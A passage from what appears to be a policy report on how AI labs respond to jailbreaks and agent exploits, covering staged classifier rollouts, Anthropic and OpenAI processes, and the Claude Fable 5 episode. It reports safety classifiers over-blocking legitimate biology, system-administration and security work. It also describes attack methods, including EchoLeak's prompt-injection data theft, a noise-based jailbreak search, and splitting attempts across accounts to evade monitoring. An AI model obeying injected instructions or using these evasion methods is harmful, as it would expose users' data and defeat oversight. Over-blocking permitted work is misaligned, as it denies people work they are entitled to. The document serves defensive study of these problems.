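The first three come from Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026), and the last from Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Cloudflare's notices. In May, Cloudflare also reviewed 12 newly announced flaws in React and Next.js. For nine, it concluded that it couldn't safely turn on a rule for everyone because the rule might break customers' websites. It suggested custom rules for five of the nine. A lab can similarly let a business customer with an unusual need choose a stricter or looser setting.

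### A release system for AI protections

At Cisco, Swanda and colleagues designed their defense against attacks on language models for staged releases, citing the CrowdStrike and McAfee failures as the kind of event they wanted to avoid. Their system never edits a version already in use. A new version goes live alongside the old one, and a central program controls which version checks each customer's requests. To roll back, staff switch the customer's requests back to the old version.

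This also lets engineers and classifier specialists work at different speeds. An engineer can release a bug fix as a new version without disturbing existing customers, while specialists spend weeks testing a classifier.

Signatures take the faster route, in three steps:

1. The system runs the new signatures on every prompt in Cisco's database and lists the differences from the previous set. Staff look for prompts that the new set blocks unexpectedly.
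2. In a test environment, the complete defense checks a large collection of prompts again. The classifiers haven't changed, so the system reuses their stored scores, which makes this step quick and cheap.
3. Customers receive the signatures gradually, after a period in shadow mode if staff want more evidence.

Cisco releases a new classifier more slowly. Staff compare it with the old one on a selected set of prompts and write signatures to correct any systematic mistakes. They then run it in shadow mode on live traffic before moving customers to it. They decide whether to proceed by comparing false positives, attacks caught and the overall share of requests flagged. Some customers don't let Cisco read their prompts, so for those customers it has to rely partly on artificial or previously collected prompts.

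The design handles several of the failures above well. It keeps the old version ready, which Cloudflare didn't do in 2019, and it covers signatures and the logic that combines them as well as classifiers. But there is little evidence that it works. Swanda and colleagues don't report how often they have rolled back a release, how many faults each stage caught or how long a signature takes to reach every customer.

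### How long the first stage should last

The first stage has to last long enough for staff to distinguish a real rise in false positives from chance. Suppose the old classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and the lab wants to notice if the new one blocks 0.2%. It compares two groups of users, one on each version. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (95% confidence) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (80% power). The number of harmless requests needed in each group is approximately:

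n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

*p1* and *p2* are the two false positive rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen confidence and power. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, *n* is about 23,500 requests per group. The old classifier would wrongly block about 23 requests in its group and the new one about 47, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

On the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day, a 1% stage receives 100,000 of them, so 23,500 arrive in under six hours. Larger faults show up much sooner, and smaller ones much later.

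| False positive rate rises from 0.1% to | Harmless requests needed in each group | Time in a 1% stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 1,100 | about 15 minutes |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | under 6 hours |
| 0.15% | about 78,000 | about 19 hours |
| 0.11% | about 1.6 million | about 16 days |

The lab can use these figures without reading every blocked request, because harmful requests are so rare on this service that a jump in total blocks is enough to signal a problem. The first stage would include only about one harmful request a day, so it provides almost no evidence of whether the update stops attacks. The lab has to test that beforehand, with known jailbreaks and variants of them.

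**Grouped users.** The formula assumes requests are independent, but one person's requests tend to resemble each other. If the new classifier blocks a chemistry teacher once, it will probably block them again. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of requests per user and ρ measures how similar a user's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 requests per user and a ρ of 0.05, the lab needs almost twice as many requests, which takes about 11 hours. If the users are companies that send 1,000 requests each, it needs about 51 times as many, which takes 12 days. Including more companies and counting fewer requests from each may be quicker.

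Assigning each request to a version at random would avoid most of this problem, but a user could then see the same question refused and answered a minute later, and someone with a jailbreak could keep trying until a request reached the old version.

In a 1% stage, the small area of law from the poisoning example would account for only about 50 requests a day. At that volume, detecting a doubling of its block rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would take well over a year. A large failure is easier to detect if someone counts blocks by subject. If a poisoned update blocks 98% of these questions, the first three will probably all be blocked, and they arrive within about an hour and a half. Someone who watches only the total would need about 19 hours to confirm a change.

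Checking the results repeatedly also causes false alarms. If staff check the accumulating results ten times and stop the release whenever the difference passes the 95% threshold, they will stop about 19% of good updates, not 5%. They can use a stricter threshold for early checks, or accept more false alarms because a needless pause may do little harm. A pause does more harm when people are using the jailbreak that the update is meant to block.

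The lab can answer many of these questions sooner in shadow mode, by running the new classifier in the background on all traffic. It would then have 23,500 requests in less than four minutes, and the comparison would be more precise because both versions judge the same requests. Even a rare subject gets 5,000 requests a day. The lab has to pay to run two classifiers, and given Cloudflare's experience in 2019, it should start with a small share of traffic in case the new one overloads its servers. A short live stage is still worthwhile, because shadow mode can't show how people react to being refused or whether an agent recovers when a block interrupts its work.

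### Skipping stages in an emergency

There are two good objections to releasing a new classifier in stages when people are already using an attack: most users stay exposed, and attackers can study the first stage. Someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one with the new classifier. By sending the same prompts from all of them, they can see what the lab is trying to block and look for a variant while the original attack still works on the other accounts.

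Staging need not add much exposure, because a stage can be short. At the $500 of harm per hour used earlier to set a deadline, a 15-minute stage allows about $125 of harm, and it would reveal a tenfold rise in false positives or a classifier that crashes. If a serious fault would do $1,000,000 of damage, even a one in 8,000 chance of catching one justifies the stage. The lab can also give everyone a narrow signature at once and stage only the retrained classifier, which is roughly what Swanda and colleagues do.

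How much a staged release helps attackers depends on who already knows the jailbreak. If it is public, the first stage doesn't reveal much, though it may still help someone search for variants. If only a trusted reporter knows it, the lab has time to run the new defense in shadow mode, which doesn't change any answers, so attackers have nothing to study. A lab could also put every new account in the first stage, so that an attacker can't compare the old and new defenses by opening 100 accounts.

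In the cases above, companies rarely skipped stages because of an emergency. CrowdStrike's update was routine, Cloudflare's 2019 rule was a minor change, and its bot detector updated automatically. Even in December 2025, the urgent change went out gradually, and the one that went everywhere at once could have waited. Companies built a fast release process for emergencies and then used it for ordinary work. A lab that keeps such a process should require a named person to approve each use, and review afterward whether the hurry was justified.

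Still, the case for skipping stages is stronger for an AI lab than for CrowdStrike. At full traffic, staff can detect a doubling of false positives in minutes, and the lab can roll back the update on its own servers. If this takes 25 minutes, as it did for Cloudflare in December, a full release would wrongly block about 170 extra requests, compared with about two in a 1% stage. Few labs would leave a dangerous jailbreak open for six hours to avoid about 170 mistaken refusals.

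A fault that blocks every request, however, would stop about 174,000 of them in 25 minutes, including any from staff who rely on the lab's own model to find the cause. The 15-minute stage is meant to catch such faults. After that stage, a lab facing an active attack could reasonably expand the release from 1% directly to everyone, as long as the old version is still loaded and staff have recently practiced switching back to it.

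## What AI labs have in place for jailbreaks and agent exploits

A lab can release a fix within hours only if it has already decided who watches for attacks, who may change a defense, and how to tell whether the change worked. Anthropic published its decisions on these points in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons.

### Anthropic's plan and its estimate

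Anthropic expects to learn about new jailbreaks from several sources. Its offline monitors scan stored conversations for them, and outside researchers report them for a bounty. It also hires firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access keys belonging to customers whom Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers.

When a jailbreak turns up, staff rate its severity and try to strengthen the classifiers "within days to weeks", as Anthropic put it. They choose a fix based on whether the jailbreak is public, the quality of the answers it gets, how much work each fix takes and how much each would bother ordinary users.

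Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though deploying it could add days. At that rate, computing takes less than three hours of a ten-day repair. The rest presumably goes to confirming the report, checking the data and releasing the update, so a lab that wants to be faster should start with those steps.

The company tested this process on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. Engineers split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the one by Peng and colleagues because real people wrote the later attacks. But those people were attacking the old classifier and could not look for gaps in the new one.

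After the update, the classifier also flagged 21.5% of a set of expert-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that additional harmless examples from advanced biology would correct this. Without them, five increases of this size would bring the share above a third.

Anthropic also expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Outsiders could check this estimate if they knew when each jailbreak became public and when it was fixed. The estimate depends on jailbreaks being rare as well as on quick repairs. If each jailbreak stays open for ten days, a new one can appear only once every 50 to 100 days. If repairs take two days, one can appear every 10 to 20 days.

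In 2025 there was decent evidence that universal jailbreaks were rare. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours, according to The Decoder. This doesn't refute Anthropic's estimate, because AISI's testers are experts and they tested another company's model on another subject, but it makes it less safe to assume that universal jailbreaks are rare.

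Better methods are part of the reason. An attacker normally can't tell from a refusal how close the prompt came to working. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes a technique from AISI that gets around this. The attacker garbles a batch of harmful prompts with random noise until some of them get through, then adjusts the attack text to increase the share that succeed while gradually removing the noise. By the end, the prompts are readable and still get through. The search presumably produces many blocked requests, which gives the lab a chance to notice it if someone can see that the requests are connected.

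Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, must investigate and act within 30 days if new evidence could seriously weaken the case for the safeguards. That deadline is reasonable for rethinking a defense but far too slow for a jailbreak in active use. The published version of the plan doesn't name anyone who approves an ordinary classifier update. It also lists stronger measures, such as slower and more expensive classifiers, as possibilities but doesn't commit to them.

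### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI has described its arrangements mostly in accounts of particular products and models. The main source for the Atlas browser agent is the December 2025 account that included the resignation letter attack.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who looks for attacks | Monitors, bounty hunters, hired intelligence firms, government testers | Automated attackers, expert testers, monitoring for attacks on its products |
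| Stated speed | Often 1 to 10 days for a classifier; weeks to months for a new kind of defense; immediate stopgaps for the worst jailbreaks | A "rapid response loop" for Atlas, with no number of days |
| Who approves a change | An officer for serious changes in risk; nobody named for routine updates | Nobody named in the Atlas account |
| What it publishes afterward | Risk reports, system cards, reports on misuse | System cards, accounts of particular attacks |

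OpenAI relies more visibly on automation. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue the search while the model was in use. GPU hours measure effort, but it would be more useful to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how long each took to fix.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. Such frameworks deal mainly with which dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards before release, and a company can have strict rules about that without promising a repair time. Google's bounty rules and Microsoft's repair of a flaw in Copilot, described below, show more about what happens after someone reports a problem.

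Anthropic tells the public a fair amount about who misuses its models. In September 2026, it described cases from the previous nine months and gave its internal code names for the groups behind them (Anthropic, 2026). But neither its 2025 plan nor OpenAI's Atlas account lists individual attacks with the dates they were reported and fixed. Cloudflare publishes timelines of its outages. Similar timelines for serious jailbreaks, released once the fix is in place, would show how many days "days to weeks" usually means.

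### Who checks that the fix worked

A lab can test its own fix, but it has an interest in the result. An outside check can also fail, as happened with GPT-5.5. AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

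McAfee had a similar problem in 2010, when it tested its signatures on the wrong setup. An outside tester needs the exact version that customers will get, and the lab should confirm that the tester has it before testing starts, since there may be no time to repeat the test.

In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. Anthropic has already learned of one universal jailbreak through its work with government testers at AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An automated system had developed it from a weaker jailbreak. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) concludes from the company's August 2026 risk report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic aims for its internal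 testers to outperform all its bounty hunters combined.

CNAS proposes a larger government role, with CAISI and the National Security Agency running a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants on other companies' models, rate the severity and authorize publication. Responses would range from a patch, to limiting access to people who verify their identity, to ending public access. This process would have helped with Inception, which worked on eight services, and with the dispute over Fable 5 in June. Waiting for two agencies would probably be a mistake for a routine classifier update, because their review could easily take longer than the repair. A lab can inform them and release the fix at the same time.

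### EchoLeak: an agent exploit with a patch

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

EchoLeak is a type of attack that Willison (2025) says had already appeared in a dozen products. A prompt injection makes the assistant look up private data and put it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. Usually the data leaves when the user clicks the link, but EchoLeak was worse because it didn't require any particular action from the user.

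Microsoft handled it like any other software flaw. The flaw received a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and a CVSS severity score of 9.3, or critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalized the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

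About four months is a long time to take to fix a critical flaw in a service the company runs itself. It turned out well because the researchers kept the flaw private. If someone had published the email in February, Microsoft would have needed a temporary fix within hours, perhaps blocking Copilot from reading mail from strangers.

EchoLeak, like the resignation letter attack, would fit Anthropic's draft severity scale badly. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS but would probably rate as only informational on Anthropic's scale.

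Willison explains why a patch can work here even though nobody can patch prompt injection in general. Data theft of this kind requires access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". If engineers remove the way to send data out, attackers can't steal it however they word the email, until someone finds another way out. The assistant can still follow hidden instructions, though, so an injected email might make it give a false summary of a contract.

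Staff who receive an agent exploit should therefore ask whether they can remove any part of it. If the agent could do the damage only because of a careless link or permission, they can fix that like any other software vulnerability and issue a CVE. If the agent needs every ability that the attacker used, they can only try to make the attack succeed less often.

### OpenAI's browser agent: making attacks rarer

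An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies. The resignation letter attack on Atlas used both abilities, so OpenAI couldn't remove them without removing the product.

OpenAI instead tries to find injections before outsiders do. It trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out what the agent would do. The attacker then reads the agent's reasoning and actions and revises the injection, repeating the process if necessary. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

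OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that still work, as it did for the December 2025 update. When monitoring detects outsiders using a new technique, staff can have the automated attacker imitate it and then train the agent against those attacks too.

The attacker found strategies that hadn't come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and it could lead the agent through harmful tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps. This is good evidence that the search works. There is much less evidence about the defense, because OpenAI doesn't report success rates from before and after the update or the time from discovery to release. The later figure for GPT-5.6 supplies neither, since it concerns jailbreaks and measures only computing time.

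Even a large drop in the success rate of injections gives limited protection against an attacker who can send email in bulk. If training cuts the rate from 2% to 0.2%, an attacker who emails 10,000 agents hijacks 20 instead of 200, but can get back to 200 by emailing 100,000. Defending against this attacker also requires a way to detect the bulk mailing, such as a spam filter, or limits on what a hijacked agent can do.

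### Confirmation prompts and tool limits in an emergency

Atlas has several such limits, including logged-out use and requests for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. Fortune (2025) also mentions a "Watch Mode", meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, the company's coding agent lets developers set a list of allowed or forbidden websites for each project.

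These differ from a classifier in an emergency. Suppose an injected email reaches 10,000 agents and would make 200 of them forward private files.

| Emergency measure | Agents that forward files | After the attacker rewords the email to evade the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Classifier that catches 90% of the emails | 20 | 200 |
| Confirmation prompt that 80% of users refuse | 40 | 40 |
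| Both | 4 | 40 |
| Sending switched off | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and the combined figure assumes that the two defenses fail independently. The last column is still the important one, because the classifier's protection may not last until the proper fix is ready. Switching off sending works against any wording, but it takes the feature away from every user.

Confirmation prompts are a compromise, and 80% is probably optimistic. If one prompt in 100,000 comes from an attack and a user sees 20 a day, they will see an attack about once every 14 years. Almost anyone would have stopped reading the prompts by then. An attacker can also pick an action the user expects. In the resignation letter attack, the user had asked for an out-of-office message, so a prompt asking whether to send an email might not have seemed strange. To be of much use, the prompt has to show the recipient and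 the text of the email.

Lists of allowed sites have a similar weakness. An allowed site may contain text from strangers, such as comments on a code repository, so an agent restricted to the list can still read something unsafe.

A sensible response to an active attack is to restrict the tool first, add a classifier once it has passed its tests, and then restore the tool with extra confirmation prompts for a week or two. If the prompts are permanent, users will learn to click through them, and the prompts won't work in the next emergency.

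### OpenAI's cyber classifiers and the programmers they flagged

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with new classifiers for signs of hacking. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI warned that developers and security professionals might notice the effects while it adjusted the classifiers, and offered wider access to people who verified their identity.

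A week later, a paying customer complained on the forum Hacker News, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. The customer wrote that the problem was "back" despite identity verification, so any earlier fix hadn't lasted. The customer suspected that a classifier was to blame, but one user's log isn't enough to confirm that or to determine how many people were affected.

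Users had to discover this fallback themselves. A programmer who doesn't know about it may spend an afternoon wondering why the code got worse, and can't report a false positive without knowing that one occurred. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 when it sends their request to another model.

By the end of April there was a routine for handling false positives. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, Vaughan (2026) advises people to report the false positive with a feedback command, run a short test that prints the name of the model answering them, and reword anything that sounds like hacking. The reports help OpenAI tune the classifier. Rewording is useful for honest programmers, but attackers would do it too.

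Complaints about false positives continued. Vaughan (2026) counted at least ten substantial reports between April and July, from people doing system administration, routine maintenance of their own code and authorized defensive work. One called the coding app "operationally unusable" for defending networks after GPT-5.6 arrived. Ten reports among a huge number of users are not enough to estimate the false positive rate, but they show that the problem persisted across several models, and there is no clear date when it could be called fixed.

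Vaughan blames part of the trouble on classifiers that follow a written prompt. When staff edit the prompt, they can unintentionally change which requests are blocked, and no set of tests can guarantee that every edit is an improvement. But a lab can catch many of these mistakes by adding routine maintenance requests to its list of requests that a new version must never block.

### 133 million exchanges without the classifiers

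An update protects only the traffic that passes through the defense. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a large amount of traffic hadn't.

Like other labs, Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors handled the vetting, and many had no screening that would have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors.

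This happened because the traffic carried a flag meant for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Conversations with this flag therefore never reached a reviewer, and the usual records would have shown nothing wrong.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from deliberate testing, which leaves 62. That small remainder is reassuring as long as Sonnet 5 can recognize a carefully disguised weapons question.

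Anthropic had anticipated this kind of failure in its 2025 plan. In a footnote, the company said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down as similar to, but worse than, one when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such periods to be rare. This one lasted eleven months for 50,000 people. Anthropic also promised to take regular inventory of where its models were running and whether the classifiers covered them. Presumably nobody counted the contractors' platform as a deployment.

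Finding and closing such gaps can stop more harmful requests than improving the classifier. The hypothetical service from earlier receives 100 harmful requests a day, and its classifier catches 95% of those it reads. If five of the 100 arrive by a route without the classifier, about ten get through each day instead of five. Improving the classifier from 95% to 99% would reduce this to about six. Closing the gap without changing the classifier would reduce it to five, and may only require correcting a setting.

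A lab can look for gaps in its defenses by sending a known harmful request every day through each product, cloud provider and type of account, and raising an alarm if any of them answers it. Blocking and logging should also have separate switches, so that one wrong flag can't turn off both the defense and the logs that would show it was off.

Some routes to a model lack the classifiers by design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Improving Fable's classifier does not protect against someone who steals a Mythos customer's access key. The August risk report describes a related case in which a few contractors obtained a key for the earlier Mythos Preview and could talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

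The company's main worry about the contractor gap, which thezvi shares, is that there may be others like it. He adds that if someone told him they had bypassed the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route without any. Triage staff should check for this before writing variants, since retraining a classifier can't help if the request never reached it.

### Attacks that the lab isn't allowed to keep

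To learn from an attack, a lab also needs a copy of it. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, buy access on the condition that the lab deletes every prompt and answer immediately, an arrangement called *zero data retention*. A live classifier still works under these terms because it checks each request as it arrives, but the lab keeps no record of a jailbreak that gets past it.

The missing records matter most for attacks that are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. Someone who spreads them over 30 accounts makes only ten attempts from each, and a system that keeps no record of requests can't connect those attempts.

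When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero data retention. By default, none of its staff can read them, but a small group of reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires otherwise.

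Thirty days of records is enough to find out who used a jailbreak in the weeks before someone reported it. It is less useful against a weapons project that takes months, because the earliest questions may be deleted before the later ones look suspicious.

In September, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement after businesses objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes pushback from companies that couldn't use the models with sensitive information. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own approach, Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts.

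Anthropic's replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under its encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. The company planned to introduce the system in stages during the fall and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

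This is a good solution to the privacy problem. A bank's own staff are allowed to read its confidential files and can tell whether a strange request came from a colleague or from a thief with a colleague's password. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to find the staff to review the alerts, and a team that already has too many may take days to reach the one about a new jailbreak. The arrangement also assumes that the customer is honest, since a company set up to misuse the model would receive the warnings about itself.

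The arrangement may not help much with updates, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how a jailbreak confirmed by a customer's staff would reach the people who retrain the classifier. Anthropic says it never trains on business customers' data without explicit permission, so by default the best sample of a new attack could stay in a bank's storage while the same attack works elsewhere.

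Customers could share an attack without sharing their data, since a description of how it works is usually enough for the lab's staff to write their own examples. In its contracts, the lab could ask customers to send such a description, with names and confidential details removed, within a day or two of confirming a jailbreak.

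## Claude Fable 5: an emergency update and its correction, June to November 2026

In 2026 Anthropic publicly carried out most of the steps of an update on one model, Claude Fable 5. It released the model with very broad filters, withdrew it under a government order after a reported jailbreak, restored it with a stricter classifier, and then loosened the filters three times.

### June 9: a launch with broad filters

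In April, Anthropic gave its first model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations that secure important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released a successor in two forms. Everyone got Fable 5, which had all its safeguards, and the Glasswing organizations got Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to answer instead, and the user was supposed to be told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each session has ten requests and each affected session has one fallback, that would be at most 0.5% of requests. This could still be ten times the refusal rate of the classifiers Anthropic was running in December 2025, although those covered fewer subjects.

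The biology filter was especially broad. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialized software without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the company sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model.

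Anthropic knew this would block many harmless requests. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, described the settings as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). She told Fortune (2026) that the company was already working on improvements. Anthropic said in August that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while staff refined the classifiers.

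In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. Bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress toward one in a short test.

Fallback also worked as intended on hacking tests. Anthropic reported in Fable 5's system card that the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept sending the tasks to Opus 4.8. Fallback therefore removed Fable 5's extra ability, but an attacker could still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

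### How the safety margin works

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly harmful).

| Request | Score | Score if the user disguises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write ransomware | 95 | 70 |
| Break into a company's network | 75 | 50 |
| Find security flaws in this code | 50 | 25 |
| Debug this login page | 35 | 10 |

If the classifier blocks every request that scores 70 or higher, it stops the first two requests when people ask openly, but a jailbreak that lowers every score by 25 gets the network attack through. If it blocks everything from 45 up, it still stops the disguised network attack. The same jailbreak then works only for the request to find flaws in code, which is much less dangerous. The band from 45 to 70 is the safety margin, and it means the classifier also blocks people who openly ask for help finding flaws in their own code.

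Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the example, this would lower the cutoff to 30, which would also block the debugging request.

A lab can reduce these false positives by raising the cutoff again, but then more disguised attacks succeed. It can also train a classifier that scores the debugging request lower, decide that finding flaws is no longer dangerous enough to block, or find out who is asking. Between August and November, Anthropic took at least the last three of these steps.

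### Complaints in the first week

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics. About three weeks later, Anthropic published its list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, and it meant to allow incident response. Lee had therefore found false positives by the company's own standard, though one person's experience doesn't show how common they were.

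A pseudonymous tester measured the rate in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

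Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One of the questions that Fable 5 blocked was about natural selection in giraffes.

The overall 36% rate depends on which subjects the tester chose, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. If one session in 50 is about biology, chemistry or medicine, a filter that interferes with every such session affects only 2% of all sessions.

The sample is also small, and the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of choosing them at random. The classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasized, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The result for high-school biology alone is stronger evidence. The classifier blocked all 15 questions, so the true rate is very probably above 80%, which fits Anthropic's statement that it launched with almost all biology blocked.

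The computer security result looks inconsistent with Lee's complaint, possibly because the classifier reacted mainly to requests to do security work. Lee wanted the model to do such work, while the exam questions tested concepts.

The tester also found that the fallback didn't always happen. When the tester ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from a script, each block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. In a job that several agents share, one such error could stop the whole job. A false positive does more harm when the fallback fails, so a lab should test the fallback in every product that uses the classifier.

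Anthropic also responded to people who thought the safeguards were too weak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak that week. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but that this left the separate classifiers in place. It also said that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5.

### June 12: the government order

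Fable 5 was available for three days. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed sources:

- **Thursday evening and Friday morning:** At least five other companies also called officials. The officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
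- **1 p.m. Friday:** The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company, and cited a national security threat without giving details.
- **About 5:30 p.m.:** The White House sent a letter imposing export controls.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

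The order concerned the jailbreak that Katie Moussouris reviewed, which was essentially to ask Fable 5 to "fix this code" instead of requesting a security review. Mowshowitz quotes her in *The Once And Future Fable #3* as saying that some of the code contained publicly known flaws and that the researchers had planted flaws in the rest. Manual steps then turned the model's output into scripts that tested the patches.

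Anthropic's later account adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to much the same thing, because a script that checks whether a patch works often has to try the attack.

### Should Anthropic have acted at once?

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the government's side on X that weekend. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly", as Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

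An official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none was as capable as Mythos. Another source said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested older and rival models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases across the industry.

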